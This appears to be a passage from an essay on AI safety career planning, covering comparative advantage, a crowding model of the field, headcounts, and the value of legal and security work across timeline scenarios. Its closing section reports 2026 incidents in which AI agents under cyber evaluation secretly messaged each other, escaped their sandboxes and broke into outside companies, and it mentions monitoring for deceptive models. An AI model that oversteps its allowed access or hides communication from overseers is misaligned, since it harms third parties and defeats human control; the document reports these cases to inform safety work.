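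The pool of candidates will also change. Nadia might take the policy post because nobody else can do it, then find two years later that several better candidates have arrived and her research skills are out of date. This is a smaller worry if she expects the crucial decisions to be made within those two years. Before spending several years training for a role that is short of people today, she should ask whether the shortage will last.

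### How much weight to give it

*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a forum post by someone who talks to job applicants at the Centre for Effective Altruism, concludes that the concept misleads people more often than it helps them. Its example is an applicant who is the best in the world at optimising his company's obscure database. No effective altruist organisation needs that skill, so he stays in his job and leaves the charity jobs to people with a comparative advantage in them. He has considered how rare his skill is but not how much good it does, and the world may need a mediocre graphic designer at a charity more than it needs someone to optimise that database brilliantly.

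The applicant has misused the concept, since comparative advantage depends on the value of each job as well as on who can do it. A lawyer could make the same mistake by staying in an obscure area of copyright law because nobody knows it better. The post's stronger objection is that candidates rarely know who else has applied, so it recommends that they apply and let the manager compare them. This is good advice for Nadia too. The post accepts that comparative advantage is the right tool when two friends are the only candidates for two jobs with one place each, and Nadia is questioning managers to find out how close she is to that case.

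The claim that comparative advantage usually misleads people is harder to assess, because it rests on the author's conversations with applicants. Those conversations may leave out people who correctly concluded that someone else should have the job and so never applied.

80,000 Hours advises people to start from their single-player advantage and adjust it if they find good evidence about others. Nadia would therefore start with research, and move to policy if she learns that someone like Omar will do the research and nobody like Priya wants the policy job. This is a sensible default because the evidence for adjusting is often missing and the loss from a wrong choice is small. If Nadia wrongly stays in research, she loses 2 units out of 9. If she wrongly moves to policy and Omar takes neither post, she loses 1 out of 6.

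Some people in effective altruism go much further and argue that people should follow their comparative advantage even into causes they consider less important, as long as others do the same. Suppose Farah thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger but trained as a virologist, while Tom thinks engineered pandemics are the greatest danger but trained in machine learning. Each would produce 5 units of work in the field they trained in and 2 in the other. Each problem would get 2 units if both followed their beliefs and 5 if both followed their training, so both would consider the second outcome better.

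This argument holds even without diminishing returns, but it depends on a mismatch between skills and beliefs, and above all on how the other person responds. Farah would most like Tom to join her in alignment, which would give her favourite problem 7 units. Tom would likewise prefer Farah to join him in pandemic work, so without some trust they may both stay put. Career bargains are also hard to keep. If Tom goes back to pandemics after three years, Farah can't easily recover the years she spent away from alignment. People who favour such swaps admit that they will seldom be practical, and suggest that a donor could instead fund the cause that someone leaves.

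Farah may not need a bargain, though. If she values a unit of work on pandemics at more than 0.4 units of work on alignment, her 5 units there are worth more to her than the 2 she would produce in alignment. 80,000 Hours makes a similar case for people with medical training who think AI is the more pressing risk, and gives the example of Greg Lewis, a doctor who went into biological risk partly because so few others in the community had his background. Someone who believes misuse matters a little less than misalignment can therefore choose the work she is better at without a bargain. If she thinks misuse matters a hundred times less, she would need a bargain with a very reliable partner.

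## How the field is already spread across scenarios

Nadia had only a few rivals for two posts. She can't find out what each person would do in a field of a thousand or more, but she can ask how many already work on each scenario.

### A model of crowding

Suppose the fast misalignment scenario has a probability of 30%, and slow and misuse-dominated scenarios share the other 70%. Suppose also that any given number of people would do three times as much good in the fast scenario, if it came true, as in the others. Multiplying probability by leverage gives a weight of 0.9 for the fast scenario and 0.7 for the rest. If *x* people prepare for the fast scenario and *y* for the others, let the value of all their work be

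$$V = 0.9\sqrt{x} + 0.7\sqrt{y}$$

If the good done grows with the square root of the number of people, four times as many people do only twice as much good. With *x* people already on the fast side and *y* on the other, the next person adds about 0.45/√*x* on the fast side or 0.35/√*y* on the other.

| People on the fast scenario | People on slow and misuse scenarios | Total value | Value of an extra person on the slow and misuse side, relative to the fast side |
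|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 10.3 | 3.39 |
| 80 | 20 | 11.2 | 1.56 |
| 62 | 38 | 11.4 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 11.3 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 70 | 10.8 | 0.51 |

The total is highest when people are split in proportion to the squared weights, 0.81 to 0.49, which puts about 62 people in the fast scenario and 38 in the other. Sending all 100 to the fast scenario because it has the larger weight would give a total of only 9.

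If 62% of the field works on the fast scenario and 38% on slow or misuse-dominated ones, an extra person of average ability adds the same on either side, so she should go where her fit is better. If the split is 80 to 20, she should prepare for a slow or misuse-dominated world unless her fit for work on the fast scenario is more than 1.56 times as high. The 80 to 20 split reduces the field's total contribution by only about 2%, so a funder concerned with the total could reasonably ignore the imbalance, even though it should affect a newcomer's choice.

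Crowding doesn't matter much for the lawyer because her fit is so uneven. If her choice is between alignment research for the fast scenario and regulation for the slow one, she is ten times better suited to regulation. Crowding would reverse her choice only if fewer than 2 people in 100 were working on the fast scenario. With the more generous estimate of 0.6 for her fit in alignment research, the threshold would be 13 in 100.

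The square root is a guess, and the best split depends heavily on it. If value rises with the number of people to the power of 0.8, so that returns diminish more slowly, the best split is 78 to 22, and a field split 80 to 20 is almost exactly right. If returns don't diminish at all, everyone should work on the fast scenario. Nobody seems to have measured how fast returns diminish in AI safety.

An imbalance also shrinks as people respond to it. If the split is 80 people to 20, the slow side needs 28 newcomers before people should again go by fit. In a field that grows by a quarter each year, those 28 could arrive in a little over a year. Advice to move to the neglected side can therefore be out of date by the time most readers have acted on it.

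Combining this model with published leverage estimates risks counting crowding twice. The model's factor of three compares equal numbers of people, whereas Multiplier's factor of 3 for work before 2029 already includes the fact that few people are doing such work. Putting Multiplier's figure into the model would therefore adjust for crowding a second time. The same mistake is possible in the other direction. At 80 to 20, the next person adds 1.56 times as much on the slow side. Someone who doubles that figure because the fast side has four times as many people gets 3.1, which is too high because the 1.56 already accounts for the split.

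### Headcounts

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed count, with an estimate of the full-time equivalents at each AI safety organisation it lists. The totals are about 600 in technical safety, across 67 active organisations, and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, across 49. The author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and published work.

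Some of the count's estimates are too low and others are too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had about 18 technical staff, while the count lists 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on governing very advanced AI. The count includes ten governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but leaves out Anthropic's. It also misses many academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

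One commenter suspected that the technical figure was 50–100% too low, which would mean 900–1,200 people. The new count's estimates for past years were higher than those in the 2022 version, and he inferred that the author keeps finding people whom earlier counts missed. But some of the rise comes from a change of method. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person. The new count uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, so it includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded.

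The same shortcut overstates past staff numbers and understates growth. In the count, technical staff grow by 21% a year and other staff by about 30%. At those rates, the field would have reached roughly 1,400 people by late 2026. Comparing the count with the same author's 2022 totals of 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers suggests faster growth, though the later count includes more organisations. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also estimated about 400 for the whole field.

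There is little for 2026 beyond a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which roughly estimates that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, which is probably too low for the whole field but closer for the AI companies Olson is writing about.

Security workers are the hardest to count. The 2025 list has 21 people at organisations labelled "AI security", about 3.5% of the technical total. The real number must be much higher. Between March 2023 and March 2026, six large AI companies advertised 314 jobs requiring information security skills on 80,000 Hours' job board, nearly half of all their postings there. The list also has Anthropic's 40 technical staff under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so anyone guarding the company's systems is missing from the security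 count.

In two posts, grantmakers at Coefficient Giving argue that security is neglected, but they don't give a headcount. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, from January 2026, names five problems that need more people, based on what its author calls a relatively shallow investigation. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* says such problems have few experts. Both posts may be right even if companies employ many security engineers, since a company can have hundreds of them and hardly anyone working on, for example, how to detect an AI system running without permission on the company's computers.

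### What employers struggle to hire for

Interviews with employers suggest which people would add most. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations were mainly short of senior researchers who can supervise others. Without enough supervisors, these organisations hire only people who can work almost independently, even when they have the money to hire more. Governance organisations were short of people who understand policy and have direct experience of government.

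MATS chose the organisations itself, and it presents the results as impressions rather than statistics. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so the finding on governance is based on only a few. Interviewees also expected to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report was.

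Todd told Qureshi (2026) that many of the organisations 80,000 Hours has surveyed say their biggest bottleneck is operations, which includes management, accounting and hiring. He also said the field badly needs people in communications and policy. He didn't mention how many organisations replied or how 80,000 Hours had chosen them.

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected every role open at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026, directly from their hiring systems. Of the 69 roles, 46% had explicitly senior titles and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. Only 11 stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four. The sample is small, and it leaves out organisations without a public feed of vacancies.

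80,000 Hours' job board gives a much larger sample of 3,654 postings over three years. About 43% called for research skills, 24% for policy, 19% for information security and 1.2% for legal skills, with some postings counted under several headings. The last figure may understate the lawyer's options, since most of the legal postings also asked for policy skills, and policy jobs may suit lawyers without requiring legal training. Public listings also miss many senior jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that employers often want people with many years of experience but may never advertise for them.

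A count of vacancies can't show what a new hire would add. An organisation with forty good applicants for every research post may still gain more from its next researcher than from its next accountant, and a post may stay vacant because the pay is poor. The MATS interviews are more useful because they describe how the shortage limits the work. If supervisors are scarce, one more supervisor adds far more than one more junior researcher, who would add little in any scenario. Research fellowships expect to train 2,000–2,500 people in 2026, more than the whole field employed in 2025, but useful research could grow by a much smaller proportion.

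### Why job titles don't reveal scenarios

Few AI safety jobs are tied to a single scenario, so job type is a poor basis for dividing the field between fast and slow. If the 600 technical workers were all on the fast side of the model and the 500 others on the slow side, the split would be about 55 to 45, and an extra person would add 17% more by preparing for the fast scenario. But the count classes the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, as non-technical. Some of the technical staff study idealised agents rather than today's models, and that research would probably take a long time to pay off. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model reduces misuse, and the same controls may help to contain a model that is trying to escape.

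The conclusion depends heavily on how people divide their time. If three-quarters of the technical workers and half of the others are preparing for the fast scenario, 64% of the field is working on it, which is almost the best split in the model. If only half of the technical workers and a quarter of the others are, the share is 39%, and an extra person adds 1.6 times as much on the fast side as on the slow side. The headcounts are consistent with both cases.

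*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) comes a little closer to what the model needs. Its website estimates how many people work on each of many research programmes, and labels the programmes by the kind of case they are meant for, such as "average" or "pessimistic". For example, it estimates that 10–100 people work on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software check an AI's written reasoning for signs of deception, and labels the programme "average". That range is too wide for the model, and the label doesn't include a date. The reviewers weren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry.

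### Is the field already betting on short timelines?

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord wrote that the world at large does too little to prepare for an early transformation, but he suspects that the people already working on AI risk hedge strongly against one and may even be betting on it. His evidence is that he sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones. He wasn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing.

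Pleas are weak evidence of what people actually work on, but they could still influence where newcomers go. *The career and the community*, an essay on careers in effective altruism, argues that careful advice loses its detail as it spreads, until people crowd into a few options that their friends admire. As an example, it says that earning money to donate became unfashionable even though no prominent person disparaged it. The essay concedes that many of its claims are unsubstantiated, but this one fits Ord's worry. People who hear "prepare for 2028" from everyone they respect may all do so, including those who would have done more good by preparing for 2040.

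Michael Dickens, replying to Ord, accepted the case for broad timelines but denied that the field hedges well against short ones. He said that much of the research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be time to act on the results. He had seen almost no reports on how to solve those problems if AI came early. The best answer he knew of was to pause AI development. He also thought the field did too much work on alignment relative to work on gaining time.

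Dickens's evidence is his own reading, and he gave no count of the reports. But he and Ord may both be right, because they sort the same work differently. Ord goes by when people expect AI to arrive, while Dickens asks whether their work would help if it arrived then. If a researcher expects transformative AI in 2028 and starts a five-year alignment project, Ord would count that as work on short timelines, but Dickens would not, because it would finish too late. Dickens's method suits the model better, since people who can't finish in time don't crowd anyone out of the fast scenario.

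Of the three, Multiplier's post on decision importance expresses the least concern about the present allocation. It calculates that 44% of leverage-adjusted decision importance falls before 2029, and its author wrote that he wasn't sure the field's distribution was "especially far off" from the one his numbers imply. He gave no headcount.

It also assumes that his weights leave out crowding, but his multiplier of 3 includes it. If the weights did leave it out, and each doubling of the people working on a period added the same amount per unit of weight, people should be divided across periods in proportion to the weights, with 44% on the years before 2029. His figures are better suited to deciding where one more person should go. In a field already allocated in the best way, an extra person would add the same everywhere, so no period should look better than another once the multiplier is applied.

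### Data that would settle it

An inexpensive survey could answer most of this. Respondents would report what they spend their time on, when the work has to be finished to be useful, and whether it reduces misalignment, misuse or both. They would also estimate how much of the work's value would remain if AI took over AI research by 2028, and how much if that happened only after 2040. They could divide their time among several scenarios, which is more accurate than assigning each job to only one.

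A survey of about 100 randomly chosen people could estimate the fast scenario's share to within ten percentage points, enough to tell 62% from 80%, if each person's work clearly fit one scenario. Finding a random sample would be harder, because it would have to include academics and the security staff of AI companies, whom the existing counts mostly miss. Coefficient Giving, which probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, could start by adding the questions to its grant forms, although its grantees aren't typical of the field.

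People may exaggerate how useful their own projects would be in every scenario. To check this, two outsiders with different AI timelines could read a sample of project plans and independently judge which work would be finished in time. If the outsiders mostly agreed with each other but not with the projects' staff, Dickens would have a strong case.

The survey still wouldn't show how quickly returns diminish. To find that out, organisations would have to record what they achieved before and after they grew, or list the projects they would start with five more people and estimate the value of each. If the fifth project looked nearly as valuable as the first, even an 80 to 20 split might be about right.

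## What policy and law skills contribute in each scenario

Governments take years to make laws, but officials can start enforcing an existing one within weeks, so legal and policy work can help even if AI develops quickly. Many people assume it helps only if AI develops slowly, and the invented example of the lawyer relied on the same assumption when it paired AI regulation with the slow world. How much her skills matter in a fast world depends on which legal job she does and when it begins to affect AI companies.

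### When the new laws start to bind

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it that December and the final, amended version in March 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months after it first passed. Illinois is no quicker, since its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026 and the law's audit requirement starts in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

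Enforcement can move much faster. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over companies that build general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

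| Date | Law | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Enforcement against builders of general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, registration and incident reports |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statements and whistleblower protection |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks and annual independent audits |
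| By 1 January 2028 | California SB 813 | Published criteria for approving AI auditors |
| By 1 January 2029 | Illinois SB 315 | First state report on incidents |

The state laws in the table apply mainly to large developers of *frontier models*, meaning companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Some state AI safety laws cover both misalignment and misuse. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. New York's definition is nearly the same, so a lawyer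 who enforces either law doesn't have to decide whether misalignment or misuse is the greater danger.

Both definitions leave out some kinds of misuse, though, such as ordinary fraud, which rarely reaches $1 billion in one incident. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, so they offer little protection against a president who used AI to entrench himself by legal means.

### Drafting and negotiating rules

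At New York's pace, a bill that passes in June 2027 would take effect at about the start of 2029. If AI takes over AI research before then, most new statutes will come too late. Someone who wants to write rules for that scenario should probably work on laws that have already passed. RAISE, for example, lets a new state office make rules without another bill.

Such a drafter could, for example, improve the definition of an incident. Illinois requires companies to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to get past its controls in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased. This year OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A similar attack might not count if nobody was hurt and the agents hadn't deceived their developer. A drafter who added such attacks to the definition could give regulators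 an early warning of misalignment.

Federal law could change all of this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary of a new version that would allow stronger state laws. Somebody who already advises her office may be able to influence that clause this winter, but a newcomer almost certainly can't.

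Drafting is worth more in a slow scenario because legislators have time to see what fails in a law and fix it, though opponents also have time to undo the law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, while xAI and the US Justice Department were challenging the original in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC thinks the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. A drafter estimating a law's benefits over ten years should allow for the chance that it won't last that long.

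If misuse is the main danger, many of the rules still have to be drafted, especially on fraud and on how governments may use AI. Rules against a coup have to be in place before anyone attempts one, so drafting them may be urgent even if the danger is years away.

### Enforcing the rules

In its first requests, the Commission asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. By November it had followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it asked how many safety incidents had occurred, how the companies had changed their practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. Those questions are directly about the fast misalignment scenario, and an official who knew what to ask could help now.

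In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But losing the European market may not stop an American company that uses its most dangerous model only internally, to speed up its own research. The state laws are better suited to that case, because they require large developers to submit summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that under current guidance these are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. New York's officials could therefore have the first summaries by the end of April 2027.

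They can do less about a worrying summary. Under either state law, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about half an hour, whereas the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would cost it $600 million. In the short run, the state laws probably do more by informing people than by punishing companies. Illinois officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, and someone has to recognise which reports are urgent.

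The offices are still small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September 2026 that New York's new AI office had named its first full-time hire, although other state staff were already working on the law. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit and began recruiting attorneys. The unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The technology lawyer could apply today, so Forethought's advice that policymakers who can start at once should plan for short timelines may apply to her too.

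Enforcers can act against misuse before January. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* explains that New York's attorney general already enforces a state data-security law and plans to use the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against hacking. Joining early also has some value in a slow scenario, because the first enforcement decisions could set the pattern for decades.

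### Auditing and compliance

From 2028, each large developer covered by SB 315 must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The report must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

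Lawyers could do much of this work, since it involves comparing what a company promised with what it did. But passing the audit would not show that a company's models are safe, because a company with a weak safety framework could pass as long as it met the law's requirements and kept its own promises.

California has made AI audits easier to trust without requiring them. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating *independent verification organisations*, which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency must first consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Someone who joins a working group in 2027 could raise the standard for every later audit.

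AB 1405, a companion law on the registration of AI auditors, became law in September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed an early version, which would have had the same agency enrol auditors and set minimum standards for audits under state law. The bill's title had changed from "enrollment" to "registration" by the time it became law, so other details may have changed too.

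Illinois's audits will contribute nothing if the crucial decisions are made by the end of 2027, and very little if they are made by the end of 2028, when some of the first reports may still be unfinished. But by Multiplier's leverage-adjusted figures, 56% of decision importance falls after 2028. Auditing is therefore a reasonable bet on all but the fastest scenarios. An auditor's work would also help against misuse, because the framework she checks must cover weapons and model theft.

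Demand for auditors could grow quickly. A draft federal bill from June would have required audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### Litigation and liability

Lawsuits usually take years, so a final judgment will rarely arrive in time for a fast scenario, but the early stages can matter sooner. Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* notes that state attorneys general can demand documents and compel testimony before suing, under ordinary consumer protection law. A lawyer who obtained a company's internal safety reports that way might change what officials believe within months.

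State lawyers may also have to defend the new laws in court. A presidential order from December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. If the task force challenged RAISE in 2027 and won an early injunction, New York could lose its incident reports in the same year that Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. Preventing that loss would be fast-scenario work, though it would look like ordinary constitutional litigation.

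Litigators have the clearest cases in misuse scenarios, because victims can often identify themselves and prove what they lost. Many states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have filed or are considering cases about AI agents that broke into other people's websites.

Neither RAISE nor SB 315 lets private people sue over violations, so anyone harmed has to rely on older law. *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) reports a New York official's warning that product liability might apply if an AI agent mishandles a user's money, regardless of the terms of service.

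In a slow scenario, lawsuits over harm from AI could gradually establish how much care AI companies owe the public. Under California's SB 813, an audit to an approved standard is relevant in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it, so the courts still decide part of that question.

### Advising officials in a crisis

If an AI system escapes or an attack is under way, officials may have only hours to respond. Under SB 315, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's emergency management and homeland security office administers the law. Its staff know how to handle disasters, but they may not know whether existing law lets them force a company to shut down a model. A lawyer who had already researched the question and drafted the order could save them a day.

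In the fast misalignment scenario, legal skill probably has the most leverage in emergency planning, because nobody could pass a new law in time. A legal adviser who does this planning would also be useful after a biological attack, although governments already have plans for epidemics. In a slow scenario, she might spend years preparing for an emergency that never comes, and would have to keep revising her plans.

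Officials in a hurry will probably call people they already know, so a newcomer has to earn their trust beforehand. The coming Congress may offer a chance to do so. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises to investigate and subpoena AI companies. Someone who joins a committee's staff for those investigations may become the person its members ask for advice when something goes wrong. In Europe, specialists can advise without becoming officials, for example through the AI Office's panel of 60 independent experts (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

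### Working inside AI companies

In a fast misalignment scenario, companies will make many of the important decisions before any official hears about them, so their lawyers may have more influence than outsiders expect. Both state laws penalise a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. If a company's lawyers persuade it to include a promise not to use a model internally until certain tests are complete, that promise becomes legally enforceable without a new statute. The company can later weaken the promise, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

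Company lawyers also help decide when the reporting period starts. Under both laws, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. On the first evening, one lawyer might conclude that the developer knows enough, while another might ask for a week of investigation.

But the company pays both of them and may prefer the second. The Illinois law protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents, which may not include the lawyer who advises on reporting them. Her duty of confidentiality could also limit what she may disclose. Before she takes the job, she should find out whether she could report a concern to the board without going through the executive responsible for it.

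If misuse is the main danger, company lawyers can help decide who gets access to risky capabilities and how fast the company cuts off an attacker. Their work may not carry over well to a slow scenario, because another company may lead by 2040.

### Routes and lead times

An American law degree takes three years full-time, followed by a bar exam, so a student who starts in autumn 2027 could be practising by about the end of 2030. Government fellowships often last a year or two, and many recruit only once a year. On a secondment, a firm lends a lawyer to a public body for perhaps six to twelve months and keeps her job open. The secondment can begin as soon as both sides agree, but a regulator may refuse if the firm also represents AI companies.

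Experienced people can often move directly into AI safety work. Todd told Qureshi that AI organisations need lawyers and other specialists. He advises applicants to ask an organisation what they should do in the next three months to become its best candidate, and to complete real work they can show. The technology lawyer could compare how the three states define an incident and send the comparison to the offices that will enforce the laws.

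The lead times below are rough guesses, based partly on Todd's view that people can enter policy within a couple of months to a year. They include the time needed to get a job and learn enough to be useful.

| Work | Experienced technology lawyer | Graduate without a law degree |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting rules | 6–12 months | 1–2 years, on a legislator's staff |
| Enforcement | 3–9 months | 1–2 years, as an analyst |
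| Auditing and compliance | 3–12 months | 1–2 years |
| Litigation | Up to 6 months if she already litigates | About 4 years |
| Crisis advice | 1–3 years | 5–10 years |
| Work inside an AI company | 3–9 months | 1–2 years, in a policy or compliance team |

The next table shows how many months her work would have an effect before AI research is fully automated, and compares her with a student who starts law school in 2027 and then joins a regulator. It assumes that she starts looking in January 2027 and needs six months to become useful, and that any statute she drafts takes effect in January 2029.

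| Automation by the end of | Lawyer at a regulator | Lawyer auditing under SB 315 | Lawyer drafting a new statute | Law student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2035 | 102 | 96 | 84 | 60 |

The choice of legal job matters a lot if automation comes by 2028, but much less if it comes in 2035, when the drafter has 82% as many months as the regulator. A month with a good statute in force may also achieve more than a month of one official's work, and the statute could still bind companies after automation. Law school looks like a poor choice for the same reason as the two-year master's degree, unless the student wants to litigate or expects AI to take a long time.

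Lead times don't show whether people become influential once they arrive, and Todd gives no figures for how many succeed or what they achieve. Before accepting a fellowship, an applicant should ask what share of everyone who started it worked in government two years later, and which decisions they affected. Ideally she would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, since people good enough to win a place might have done well anyway.

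### The case against, and some replies

Even an institution with strong powers may not use them. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties on model developers depend on the companies' own declarations. They want the Commission to build the capacity to check these declarations and to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market. Relying on companies' declarations is a serious weakness in a fast scenario, because officials who can't check them may learn nothing from them. It's also a reason to join for people with enough technical knowledge to help with the checking.

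AI regulation is also a crowded field, but most people in it probably don't work on catastrophic risk. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in US states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Besides catastrophic risk, state AI laws cover chatbots, advertising, automated decisions and pricing, and only three states have comprehensive safety laws for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that those three together set a de facto national standard. To judge how much she would add, the lawyer should therefore count only the people working on her particular problem. Another specialist in chatbot disclosure probably adds much less than another person who can interpret a report about a model that evades oversight.

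The objection about juniors is harder to answer. Todd's guess that a senior official could help 10 or 100 times as much as a graduate implies that most people who enter government will have little influence for years, and in a fast scenario they may never get any. A small new office can be an exception if a junior employee writes the first guidance because nobody else is free. At a large ministry, the same person might spend two years on briefings that nobody uses. Applicants can find out which kind of office they would be joining by asking what the last junior hire wrote and whether anyone acted on it.

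## What applied security skills contribute in each scenario

A security engineer can cut an AI system off from the internet immediately, without waiting for legislation. The events of 2026 suggest that security skills are useful in scenarios where humans lose control of AI, as well as in those dominated by misuse. Someone who expects loss of control might doubt this, because most security engineers learned their trade by defending against people, such as thieves, spies and careless colleagues.

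### The breaches of 2026

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them without many of the safeguards that its customers' models have, on machines that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the AI agents found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody had told them to do this, but they were trying to pass a test, and 93% of the test questions they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

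OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared server, security staff opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. That would have been a sound response to many ordinary break-ins. It even wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response didn't know the board existed. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were writing to each other again.

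Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later. The software developer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned of its part in the attack when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been.

The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found within two days that its models had broken into three organisations. The two organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing contractor, Irregular, had left internet access open.

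In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also traces this hack to a configuration error. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, during a test that Irregular ran. According to a news report that Willison (2026) quotes, Irregular was also involved in incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed. If so, one good security engineer at that contractor might have reduced the risk at four AI companies.

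On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face breach, at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. OpenAI now plans for serious harm that could come from malicious users of Astra or from the model's own unauthorised actions.

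### Five security jobs

Most security work on advanced AI falls into five jobs. The ratings are rough judgments of how much each job helps in each scenario.

| Job | Misuse-dominated | Fast misalignment | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | High | Medium | Medium |
| Securing the systems that train and test agents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Incident response | High | High | Medium |
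| Defending infrastructure and open-source software | High | Medium | High |
| Measuring cyber capabilities | High | High | Medium |

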